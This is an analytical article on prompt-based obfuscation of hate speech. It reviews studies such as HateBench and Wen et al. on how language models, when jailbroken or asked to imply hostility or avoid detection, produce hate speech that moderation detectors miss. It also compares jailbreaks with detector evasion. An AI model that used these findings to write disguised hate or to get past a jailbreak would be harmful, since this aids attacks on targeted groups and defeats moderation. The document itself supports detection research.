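# Prompt-based obfuscation of hate speech and how moderation can detect it

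## Hate speech, automated moderation and the habit of writing around it

Prompt-based obfuscation of hate speech is the practice of asking a language model to word hostility toward a group of people so that automated moderation does not recognise it. The user specifies the target and the attitude, and the model may express them through a metaphor, an insinuation or an argument that sounds reasonable. The practice matters because software makes many of the first decisions about what stays online on large platforms. At TikTok, automated systems detected and handled over 85% of rule violations in 2025, according to VietNamNet's *TikTok rolls out new global rules on content safety and control*. That figure slightly overstates how much the systems catch, since it can include only violations that people or software noticed.

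International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The usual reference is the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, which defines it as any communication, in speech, writing or behaviour, that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. This includes their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and other characteristics such as disability, language or sexual orientation. The target must be people, and the definition excludes contempt for a government, a religious leader or an article of faith. International law prohibits incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, but the UN definition also covers speech that does not amount to incitement.

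Platforms write their own definitions of hate speech. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy covers "direct attacks against people" on the basis of listed characteristics, and counts age only when it is combined with another listed characteristic. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* covers content that promotes violence or hatred, and its list includes age on its own, veteran status, and the victims of major violent events and their families. TikTok's *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying* rules for advertisements cover any communication that disparages people over a protected attribute. A video that incites hatred of army veterans therefore breaks YouTube's policy but may not break Meta's hateful-conduct policy. A detector that follows one company's definition will appear to make errors when judged by another's. The rules also differ in how they treat implied hostility.

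### Open, implied, argued and coded hostility

Hate speech about an invented people, the Velmari, could be explicit or implicit. "I despise the Velmari and want them gone" is explicit because the words are openly hostile. "A Velmari family moved in next door, so I bought a second padlock" is implicit because it contains no hostile words, and the reader has to infer the claim that the Velmari steal.

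Soft hate builds gradually to a hateful conclusion. For example, a courteous letter to a newspaper about school places and waiting lists might sound moderate in every sentence, yet leave the reader concluding by the last paragraph that Velmari families should not be allowed to settle in the town. Coded language relies on meanings that only a group shares. If the members of a forum have agreed to call the Velmari "the lamplighters", they will understand a complaint about lamplighters that puzzles everyone else. These forms overlap in practice, and coded language need not be hateful, since any group that wants to keep something private can use a code.

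Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, tried to classify the devices that implicit hate relies on. They began with 43 candidates from Chinese rhetoric and internet slang, dropped those without an English counterpart, merged near-duplicates, and had three annotators label 200 posts from a Chinese dataset with the ten that remained. Six devices covered about 80% of the posts: irony, metaphor, argot, pun, abbreviation and idiom. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even careful readers often disagree about which devices a post uses. Argot and abbreviation are coded language, and metaphor and irony call for inference, but the list can miss soft hate, which may be a polite argument that uses none of the six devices.

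### One post on its way through moderation

Suppose someone posts the padlock sentence on a large platform. Within moments, a detector, meaning any automated system that labels a text as hateful or not, gives it a score between 0 and 1. The platform compares the score with thresholds it set in advance. For illustration, say it deletes anything above 0.9, sends anything between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest up. The post about despising the Velmari might score 0.95 and be deleted. The padlock sentence might score 0.2, so no reviewer would see it unless a reader reported it.

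Reports still lead to removals. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry in the public database where platforms justify their moderation decisions, documents a TikTok removal from May 2026 that began with a report of harassment. But a report needs a reader who both understands the hostility and objects to it. The lamplighter forum lacks such readers, because its members don't object to the hostility and the outsiders who might object don't understand it.

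According to Google's *Transparency Report*, automated systems at YouTube flag content, human reviewers check whether it breaks the rules, and YouTube uses their decisions to train the systems. Text that is neither flagged nor reported never enters this process, so the process alone will not correct a system's failure to recognize indirect hostility.

If the reviewer finds a violation, YouTube removes the content and emails the uploader. A first offence usually brings a warning, which expires after 90 days if the uploader takes a training course and does not break the same policy again in that time. YouTube can terminate a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days. The uploader can appeal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also requires platforms to run a complaints procedure and lets users take a dispute to an outside settlement body. People who report illegal content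 can also complain if the platform rejects their report. At Meta, people rather than models usually handle appeals, according to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

### Which detectors are in use

The oldest type still in wide use is the encoder classifier, a fairly small model that developers train on human-labelled posts to score new ones. It is cheap to run and fast. The best-known service of this kind is Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day and answered each in about a tenth of a second. It still works in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day, with no new usage requests after February and no direct help for customers who have to move.

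*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and gives good reason to read older results with care. The service measures toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion. A politely worded slander of the Velmari is, on its surface, none of these. The score does not correspond to how severe a text is or how many people would object to it, yet researchers converted it to a yes or no at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Perspective still did better than academic hate speech models in tests on real-world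 data, although it performed poorly in absolute terms.

Among the alternatives, Detoxify is an open encoder classifier trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, and can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are guard models, which are language models trained specifically to label unsafe content. An operator can give them a written policy along with the text, which makes them more adaptable than a fixed classifier. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, this also lets whoever writes the policy define hate, and nobody tracks versions of these prompts any better than Jigsaw tracked versions of its model.

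An LLM moderator is a general language model that is given a written policy and asked whether a text breaks it. It needs no training for the task, which makes it the obvious replacement for the Perspective API as people lose access to it. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users who asked what to do next were told to use an LLM moderator.

Meta is making the same move at a far larger scale. It began testing moderation tools built on large language models early in 2026 and said it would cut back on outside moderators, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI did half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta aims to have AI handle more than 90% of the review workload for specific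 formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), so the 90% in Hutchinson's headline is a share of work rather than staff.

Whether this works well is in dispute. Meta employees have described a mess, with systems that miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations. These accounts could both be true, because Meta's figures are averages, and an average over everything a platform forbids can improve while the subtle cases get worse. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in March 2026 that Meta's examples of work suited to these systems were repetitive reviews of graphic content,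 drug sales and scams; the examples did not include hate speech. In October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it was researching how companies should use such models while respecting free expression.

### Counting hits and misses

Comparing detectors requires several measures, which are easiest to understand with counts. For example, a detector checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. Someone then rewords the hateful posts to hide the hostility and runs them through the same detector again.

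| Posts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, original wording | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Hateful, reworded | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful. Before the rewording, 80 of the detector's 125 flags were correct, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ (0.64 + 0.80), which is 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

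The evasion rate is the share of altered hateful texts that the detector labels harmless, here 70%. Many papers call it the attack success rate. It is hard to compare across papers because it depends on which texts are included. A researcher who rewords only the 80 posts that the detector caught at first will divide by 80 instead of 100, leaving out the 20 it had already missed. The rate also counts a reworded post as a success even if it no longer conveys anything hostile.

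Precision also depends on how common hate speech is among the posts being checked. If recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 5%, but only 100 posts in 10,000 are hateful, the detector catches 80 of them and flags 495 harmless posts. Precision drops from 64% to 14%. The share of hateful posts varies widely between test datasets. Of the datasets that Wei and colleagues used, one is half implicit hate (5,645 of 11,195 texts) and another about 6% (1,238 of 19,107). A detector with the same recall and false-positive rate on both would have much higher precision on the first.

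### From Aesop to algospeak

People wrote around censors long before automated moderation existed. The nineteenth-century Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin, who worked under tsarist censorship, called his method Aesopian language, after the Greek teller of animal fables. He wrote stories that looked innocent to the censor but had a second meaning for readers who knew how to find it. Writers under Soviet rule kept using the technique, in Russian and in other languages of the union. The internet version became known as algospeak around 2021. People change their wording so that others still understand it but automated moderation doesn't detect it, for example by writing "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex". In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

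Most familiar examples of algospeak have nothing to do with hate. Survivors of sexual violence and people who support others through self-harm use it because they fear that a filter will penalize any post on the subject, whatever it says. Creators who write about gay and lesbian life do the same. Hostile users use the same methods. Anti-vaccine groups on Facebook renamed themselves as dinner parties, and some coded terms stand for ethnic or religious groups. A moderator who treats every odd spelling as a violation will therefore penalize many people with harmless aims. Coded words can also mislead human readers. In one well-known case, an actress replied flippantly to a TikTok post about "mascara", not knowing that the word there stood for sexual abuse.

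A language model takes most of the labour out of writing around moderation. Someone working by hand has to think of a wording, try it, and think of another, while a model can return a page of alternatives in seconds. The variety is probably a bigger problem for moderators than the speed. A community's code word has to stay in use long enough for its members to learn it, which gives moderators time to learn it too and add it to a list. A word list can't catch twenty sentences that imply the same claim but share almost no words.

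The model also helps people who lack the knowledge or language skills to disguise hate speech themselves. A newcomer to a hostile forum does not know its vocabulary, and someone with a shaky command of English would struggle to write a plausible newspaper column. The model can do the writing for both, putting the hostility into a metaphor or an argument that ordinary readers can follow, so writer and audience need not agree on anything beforehand. New code words lack this advantage, because the model can coin one for the Velmari instantly but readers still have to learn what it means.

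## What a language model produces when asked to avoid detection

The most direct test of prompt-based obfuscation is in *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether detectors trained on human posts also recognise hate speech written by language models. Its main benchmark uses plain requests, and a separate set of experiments alters finished texts to get them past detectors. Only in an appendix did the researchers ask a model itself to avoid detection. The plain requests serve as the baseline for those results.

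### Hate speech on plain request

The researchers sent six models the same six one-line requests about each of 34 identity groups. Three of the requests were hostile and three were favourable or neutral. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four smaller open models, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. The researchers sent each request to each model three times without a jailbreak and three times with each of two jailbreaks, collecting 11,016 responses.

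Two of the researchers labelled each response against the UN definition of hate speech and consulted a third when they disagreed. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846 (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa). After they excluded 3,178 refusals, 7,838 texts remained, of which 3,641 were hateful and 4,197 harmless. About nine in ten of the hateful texts came from jailbroken models.

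Eight detectors then scored the texts. TweetHate, an encoder classifier trained on 13 collections of Twitter posts, came first with an F1 of 0.864. OpenAI's Moderation service scored 0.852, an open classifier called LFTW 0.825 and Perspective 0.821, while one version of Detoxify came last with 0.730. Each figure is the average of the F1 scores for finding hateful texts and for finding harmless ones. Recall was 90% for Moderation and 87% for Perspective. The Perspective result is based on its "identity attack" score, which matches hate speech more closely than its better-known toxicity score.

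Although they learned mostly from human posts, all eight detectors did better on these texts than on posts by people, where Perspective scored only 0.679. The most likely reason is that models write crude hate speech when asked for it plainly. When Shen and colleagues masked words one at a time, the ones that most changed the detectors' scores were largely group names and openly derogatory terms such as "inferior". Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, found something similar. Modified Llama 3 and Qwen models repeated a small set of insults when rewriting neutral sentences as toxic ones, so a detector that recognises those insults will do well on their output.

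### The request to avoid detection

For the appendix, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for both harmful and favourable statements about a group, worded so that hate speech detectors would miss them. They also tried a role-playing request that did not mention detectors. They labelled 100 randomly chosen responses.

The paper does not give the number of hateful texts behind each score, but it can be calculated from the scores. Every recall for the avoidance request is a multiple of 1/22, with Perspective's 0.636 equal to 14/22 and Moderation's 0.909 equal to 20/22. Combined with precision and accuracy, this gives 22 hateful texts and 21 harmless ones. The same calculation gives 44 texts for the role-play, leaving 13 of the 100, which were presumably refusals.

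The appendix reports F1 for hateful texts only, while the baseline averages F1 over both classes. The fourth column below converts the appendix results to the baseline's measure.

| Detector | F1, plain requests | F1, asked to avoid detection (as reported) | The same, averaged over both classes | Hateful texts caught, of 22 | Harmless texts flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.894 | 0.883 | 21 | 4 |
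| OpenAI Moderation | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.907 | 20 | 2 |
| HSBERT | 0.813 | 0.809 | 0.789 | 19 | 6 |
| LFTW | 0.844 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 17 | 4 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.618 | 17 | 11 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 16 | 6 |
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.718 | 0.742 | 14 | 3 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.648 | 12 | 5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that requests to avoid detection may lower detection by less effective detectors like Detoxify, while Moderation and TweetHate remain effective. The table mostly supports this, but the performance of Perspective, which was among the better detectors on plain requests, fell as much as Detoxify's.

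With so few texts, chance could have affected these results considerably. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of true values that fit a small count reasonably well, runs from about 0.43 to 0.80 for Perspective's 14 of 22. The paper does not report Perspective's recall on GPT-3.5's plain output, but it works out to about 0.94 from the published F1, the number of texts and the accuracy on harmless ones. That is well above the interval, so the drop is probably real, although its size is very uncertain. The interval for Moderation's 20 of 22 is roughly 0.72 to 0.97, so Moderation might still miss more than a quarter of such texts.

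Shen and colleagues did not publish the cut-off scores they used to count a text as hateful, but Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) worked them out from the released data in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. In at least one part of the original study, the cut-offs were 0.356 for Perspective and 0.055 for Moderation. If the appendix used the same values, a platform that acts only on scores above 0.7 would have caught no more than Perspective's 14, and quite possibly fewer.

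Moderation caught all 30 of the hateful texts from the role-play and Perspective caught 25, so an elaborate request does not by itself produce text that detectors miss.

A test like this can reveal a large effect on a particular detector, and probably did for Perspective. It can't show that Moderation or TweetHate resists disguise, because 22 texts are too few and all come from one model and one form of request. The test also measures average output, which probably understates how well hate speech can be disguised when a user reads several versions and picks the subtlest.

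### Asking for implication instead

In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for replies that implied something toxic without using toxic words, rather than leaving it to work out what detectors would miss. They used no jailbreak and gave no examples. The replies answered remarks from an existing set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

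Three annotators judged each reply, and 56.91% of the replies were toxic. For each detector, the researchers counted only the toxic replies it labelled harmless as successful evasions. They also ran the same detectors on Latent Hatred, a collection of implicit hate from hate groups on Twitter.

| Detector | Missed in Latent Hatred | Missed in GPT-3.5's toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 72.9% | 96.7% |
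| OpenAI Moderation | 74.6% | 96.7% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 42.1% | 75.1% |
| Classifier trained on BAD | 16.1% | 64.1% |
| Davinci003 | 11.4% | 58.5% |

ToxiGen is a set of machine-generated statements about minorities, and BAD is the set of conversations that supplied the remarks. Davinci003 was an early general language model from OpenAI. The researchers simply asked it for a verdict, much as a platform would use an LLM moderator today.

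Perspective and Moderation already missed nearly three quarters of the implicit hate written by people, and they missed even more of GPT-3.5's replies. The change is more striking for Davinci003, which missed about one in nine of the Twitter posts and well over half of GPT-3.5's replies. The comparison is loose, because tweets from hate groups and chatbot replies differ in more than authorship. But chance is a much smaller concern here than in HateBench. Most of the percentages fit a total of about 181 toxic replies, which puts the 95% interval for Perspective's miss rate at about 93% to 98%.

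Counting the replies that were not toxic gives a better idea of what a user would get. About 55% of requests produced a toxic reply that Perspective missed (0.569 × 0.967), compared with about 33% for Davinci003.

These figures cover toxic replies in general, not just hate speech. Wen and colleagues count a reply as toxic if it offends the user, agrees with a toxic remark or mishandles a sensitive topic. Only about a third of the toxic replies involved unfairness or discrimination, and the paper does not give separate miss rates for that third. One published example presents child labour in the Industrial Revolution as a chance to learn useful skills. It is unpleasant but attacks no protected group, so a hate speech detector would be right to let it through.

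Even so, Moderation caught 20 of 22 hateful texts in one study and about 3% of toxic replies in the other, although GPT-3.5 wrote both sets. The broader definition of toxicity explains some of this gap, and HateBench's low cut-offs may explain some too. But a lower cut-off would not have caught the two example replies that Wen and colleagues print with scores, which Perspective rated at 3.0% and 5.3% and Moderation at 0.0% and 0.1%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the request. GPT-3.5 seems to have kept much of the wording that detectors flag when the user asked only for something undetectable, but dropped it when the user asked for the toxicity to be implied.

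### The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Both tests used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and a model that writes better might also disguise hate speech better. In a separate experiment with models they had trained for the purpose, Wen and colleagues found that evasion increased with model size, from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters. HateBench seems to support this, since all eight detectors scored lower on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, and Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models. For Perspective, at least, the lower score does not mean that GPT-4 writes hate speech that the detector misses.

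| Perspective on plainly requested texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, averaged over both classes | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| Hateful texts | 1,079 | 321 |
| Harmless texts | 422 | 726 |
| Accuracy on harmless texts | 0.815 | 0.463 |
| Recall on hateful texts (calculated from the rows above) | about 0.94 | about 0.98 |
| Harmless texts that contain profanity | 17% | 53% |

Perspective caught nearly all of GPT-4's hateful texts, missing perhaps six or seven of 321. Its score fell because it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The main cause seems to be swearing. Both jailbreaks included instructions to swear constantly, and GPT-4 often did so even in complimentary texts, along the lines of "the Velmari are damn good bakers". A detector that treats profanity next to a group's name as a sign of hate will flag that compliment. This fault harms people who swear harmlessly, but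 it doesn't help anyone hide hate speech.

Shen and colleagues' second explanation is that GPT-4's prose was harder to read and its vocabulary more varied. This might well make hate speech harder to recognise, but recall should then have fallen, and Perspective's rose slightly.

Part of the drop in Perspective's F1 score, from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's output to 0.621 on GPT-4's, comes from the share of hateful texts in each set rather than from how either model writes. Hateful texts made up 72% of GPT-3.5's scored output and 31% of GPT-4's. Because F1 depends on that share, the score would have fallen to about 0.84 even if Perspective had made errors at the same rates on both models. Over-flagging accounts for nearly all of the remaining drop.

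The trend is also less general than the conclusion suggests. TweetHate's score hardly changed, from 0.840 to 0.824. Perspective scored just 0.715 on OPT, which is older than GPT-3.5, so Perspective's scores don't consistently fall as models get newer. Human labellers also agreed least on OPT's texts (an alpha of 0.610), which may be why every detector performed poorly on them.

Becker and colleagues rescored the same texts in 2026 and got F1 scores for Perspective of 0.933 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.613 on GPT-4's. Their precision and recall figures imply that they calculated F1 for hateful texts only. The original results come to about 0.93 and 0.61 on that measure, so Perspective's behaviour had barely changed, even though the gap looks wider than the one first reported. OpenAI's newer moderation model did little better, with 0.941 and 0.658.

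### Reruns on newer models

Becker and colleagues also generated new texts by sending the original six requests and two jailbreaks to nine models. Three of the models were new to the benchmark: GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, which are small OpenAI models from 2025, and Mistral-7B, an open model that anyone can run on their own hardware. Each model received 1,836 requests.

| Model | Hateful texts in the original study | Hateful texts in the rerun |
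|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | not included | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | not included | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | not included | 1,253 |

A language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the texts. Its labels matched the original human labels 86.4% of the time, and most of its errors were harmless texts labelled as hateful, which makes it less likely that the zeros are due to missed hate speech. The researchers also checked 100 texts from each model by hand and found no errors for GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b.

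The zeros are therefore probably right, but they may reflect how the model responds to jailbreaks more than how it responds to requests for hate speech. GPT-5-nano gave 315 usable answers and refused everything else. There were 306 favourable and neutral requests without a jailbreak, so it seems to have answered those and refused almost everything inside a jailbreak, including requests for compliments. These results give little idea of how the model would respond to a polite request for an insinuation without a jailbreak.

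People can still generate hateful text with other models when OpenAI's models refuse. Mistral-7B produced hateful text in 68% of its responses and refused six times in 1,836.

Becker and colleagues write that detectors do significantly worse on newer models "like GPT4 or GPT5". Their data cannot show that detectors miss more hate speech from GPT-5, because GPT-5-nano wrote none. All 16,524 of their new responses came from the plain requests, so the rerun did not repeat the appendix test either.

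Little research addresses this question so far. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) calls the use of language models to generate toxic content "comparatively understudied". Newer work includes *PersonaHate* (2026), a pipeline for generating synthetic hate speech for research. But for a bare request to avoid detection, the clearest measurement is still a test in which eight detectors of an older type, none of them an LLM moderator, scored 22 hateful texts from GPT-3.5. The closest to an LLM moderator in either study is Davinci003, which did better than the other detectors that Wen and colleagues tested but still missed more than half of the toxic replies.

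## How this differs from a jailbreak

A hateful post written with a language model has to get past both the model's refusal and the platform's detector. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse, such as hate speech. Prompt-based obfuscation instead targets the detector, which checks the finished post later, usually at a different company and without the conversation that produced it.

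The model can refuse to write a post, or the detector can catch it. If the model refuses, the user can still write something by hand, which the detector may or may not catch.

| | The detector flags the post | The detector misses the post |
|---|---|---|
| **The model refuses** | A user asks for insults about the Velmari, gets none, and types some crude ones instead. The platform deletes them. | After the same refusal, the user thinks of the padlock sentence unaided. It stays up. |
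| **The model complies** | A jailbroken model writes a page of open abuse. The platform deletes it within seconds. | The model writes a courteous letter about school places and Velmari families. It stays up. |

A jailbreak gets a model to fulfill a request it would otherwise refuse, whereas obfuscation keeps moderation from detecting a hateful post. Someone who wants a model to write such a post and wants it to stay up may need both, or only obfuscation if the model doesn't refuse the request.

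### Who can see the attempt and who can fix it

| | Jailbreak | Prompt-based obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's refusal training | The detector that reads the post |
| Test of success | The model writes what its training tells it to refuse | The detector labels the text harmless and readers still understand the hostility |
| Who can observe the attempt | The company that runs the model | That company sees the request; the platform sees only the post |
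| Repair that helps | Better refusal training, or a filter on the model's answers | A detector that recognises implied claims |

A user knows at once whether a jailbreak worked, because they can read the model's answer. Obfuscation is harder to judge. A post may stay up because the disguise worked, or because the text has become so vague that neither a person nor a machine could find anything hostile in it.

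The request is often the clearest evidence of intent, since the user may have said both whom they want to target and that they want to avoid moderation. But the company running the model rarely knows where the text ends up, and the platform where the user posts it never sees the request. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no company sees the request.

Better refusals protect only the model that has them, and the user can switch to another model. A better detector works on posts from every source, including posts by people who have never used a language model. Its errors can therefore silence people who had nothing to do with the problem, whereas a wrongful refusal only denies one user an answer.

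In practice the two barriers share some parts. Companies that host models also run detectors over conversations, and Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI used its Moderation service to measure GPT-4's toxicity before launch. A disguised text may therefore evade the host's filter for the same reason it later evades the platform's.

### What jailbreaks did to the text in HateBench

Shen and colleagues sent the same requests with and without jailbreaks, so their data show what a jailbreak changes at each barrier. The last two rows below are calculated from their published scores.

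| All six models together | No jailbreak | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3,672 | 7,344 |
| Refusals | 1,281 | 1,897 |
| Harmless texts | 2,051 | 2,146 |
| Hateful texts | 340 | 3,301 |
| Hateful share, leaving out refusals | 14% | 61% |
| OpenAI Moderation, F1 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| OpenAI Moderation, recall | about 64% | about 92% |
| OpenAI Moderation, false-positive rate | about 5% | about 31% |

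The jailbreaks had a large effect at the first barrier, raising the share of hateful texts from 9% to 45% of all responses, refusals included. Refusals fell only from 35% to 26%, which means that much of the increase replaced harmless answers. The jailbreaks also affected some friendly requests. Only 3,672 of the jailbroken requests were hostile, but 5,198 responses were hateful or refusals, so at least 1,526 requests for something favourable or neutral produced hateful text or a refusal.

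At the second barrier, the detectors did about as well on jailbroken text as on the rest, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks make models write more openly toxic sentences, which are easier to detect.

Moderation's F1 scores were very close for texts that models wrote with and without a jailbreak, but it behaved differently on the two groups. The share of hateful texts differed greatly between them, and only one split of Moderation's errors fits both F1 scores and its overall precision and recall. On that split, it missed about 36% of the hateful texts written without a jailbreak and about 8% of those written with one. It also flagged far more harmless text in the jailbreak group, as one would expect when jailbreaks tell a model to swear constantly.

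The 36% is uncertain because some of the misses may be borderline cases. Models with weak safety training, such as OPT, probably wrote many of the 340 hateful texts, and human labellers agreed least about OPT's output. Still, these jailbreaks seem to have made hate speech easier for Moderation to find, which is the opposite of what someone trying to disguise it would want.

The small appendix test allows a closer comparison because GPT-3.5 wrote all the texts. Perspective's recall was 0.636 on texts written to avoid detection and 0.833 on texts written while role-playing a bigot, a typical jailbreak device. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight if both kinds of text were equally easy to detect, so Perspective's result alone is weak evidence that the first kind is harder to detect.

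The other detectors show the same gap, though. All eight caught a larger share of the role-play texts. Together they caught hateful text in 222 of 240 readings for the role-play (93%) and 136 of 176 for the avoidance request (77%). These are repeated readings of the same 52 texts, so they don't enlarge the sample, but they do show that the gap isn't specific to Perspective.

### Where the two overlap

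If a model refuses a request to disguise hate speech, the user also needs a jailbreak, which can undermine the disguise. The jailbreaks in HateBench, for example, told the model to curse in every sentence, which would make an insinuation too obvious.

An indirect request can also get past a model's refusal without any jailbreak. Wen and colleagues simply asked GPT-3.5 for implied toxicity, and more than half of its replies contained it. A request for a letter about pressure on school places looks like ordinary office work, so a model trained to refuse demands for insults may comply.

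Models also soften hostile language without being asked. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 599 expressions, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic language, and found 23,347 sentences on the web that used them. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about tone. It refused 232 of 70,041 times, about 0.3%.

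Ten linguists then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four levels (polite, informal, derogatory and taboo) without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. Paraphrasing made 58.9% of the derogatory originals polite or informal and left 37.9% derogatory. It made 51.6% of the taboo originals informal and left only 15.6% taboo. Polite sentences mostly stayed polite.

A paraphrase with softer wording may keep the hostility of the original or remove it. For example, a sentence might use a slur for the Velmari and say they should never have been let into the country. If the paraphrase drops the slur but keeps the demand, the model has obfuscated hate speech that it was only supposed to reword. If the paraphrase drops the demand too, the hostility is gone and a detector would be right to pass the text. Ferrara and colleagues measured how offensive the wording was, so their percentages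 mix these outcomes. Some of the originals were not hateful, such as a question about HIV risk that opened with a slur.

The researchers attribute the softening to alignment training, the stage at which developers teach a model to be polite and avoid harm. This is plausible, but they tested only GPT-4o-mini and had no version without that training to compare it with. If they are right, the training that gives a model its safeguards also leads it to remove some of the words that detectors rely on. Even a user who only wants better grammar might paste in an angry post and get back a version that a detector scores much lower.

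### What developers' rules cover

The fullest public rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It forbids hateful content about protected groups, including "any language that demeans or dehumanizes", which covers polite contempt as well as slurs. In one example, a user asks for reasons to put Christians into camps, and the model should decline although the request contains no insult. In another, a user wants a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, and the model should write it without the exclusion. The spec allows hateful language when a text discusses it critically or for education.

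The Spec also treats disguised disallowed content the same as the content itself. Its examples are text written backwards, in cipher or in another language. Anyone who knows the cipher or language can recover the original, but a metaphor has no fixed rule for decoding it. The list of examples is open-ended, so a model could apply the rule to metaphors too, if it recognises them as hateful. The detector has the same difficulty, but the model has the advantage of seeing the request.

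These rules are even harder to apply to soft hate. OpenAI lets its models write persuasive political content for a general audience, and tells them to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. A letter to a newspaper about school places qualifies as such content. The rule against hateful content applies only once the model detects that the argument leads to keeping the Velmari out.

The Spec also allows models to carry out limited requests to paraphrase, translate or summarise text that the user supplies, even if they would not have written it themselves, as long as they add no new disallowed material. This exception covers "sensitive" content and appears to include hateful content, which the Spec lists as sensitive. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little from a new version of it. That reasoning fits a moderator who needs a translation much better than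 a user who wants to disguise a hateful post, because the paraphrase may stay up where the platform would delete the original. OpenAI leaves some misuse of this kind to monitoring and blocking outside the model, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. The latest revision is therefore unlikely to have reversed the Spec's position on hateful content, although details may have changed since the 2025 text.

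Anthropic's usage policy is addressed to users rather than to the model. It has a section headed "Do Not Incite Violence or Hateful Behavior", which an archived version spells out as a ban on using Anthropic's products to promote hateful behaviour or discrimination over protected attributes. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced revisions that took effect that September, partly to deal with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* forbids using agents to evade detection by running multiple accounts, or to coordinate harassment across platforms. A person who posts one careful insinuation from one account does neither, and would break only the general rule on hateful behaviour.

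None of these documents shows how often models follow the rules. In the 2026 rerun, Becker and colleagues counted refusals of plain and jailbroken requests, but not of requests to disguise hate speech.

### Models with no refusal to get past

A model learns to refuse requests during training, and this behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls those weights, and it can also filter answers, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the filters and train it further. That training can remove the refusals while leaving the model's ability to write largely intact. The licence may forbid this, but the developer can't recall the copies or force a safety update on them.

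Removing a model's refusals does not make its output subtle. Pletenev and colleagues' modified models, for example, produced repetitive insults. A user with such a model doesn't need a jailbreak but still has to get the post past a detector.

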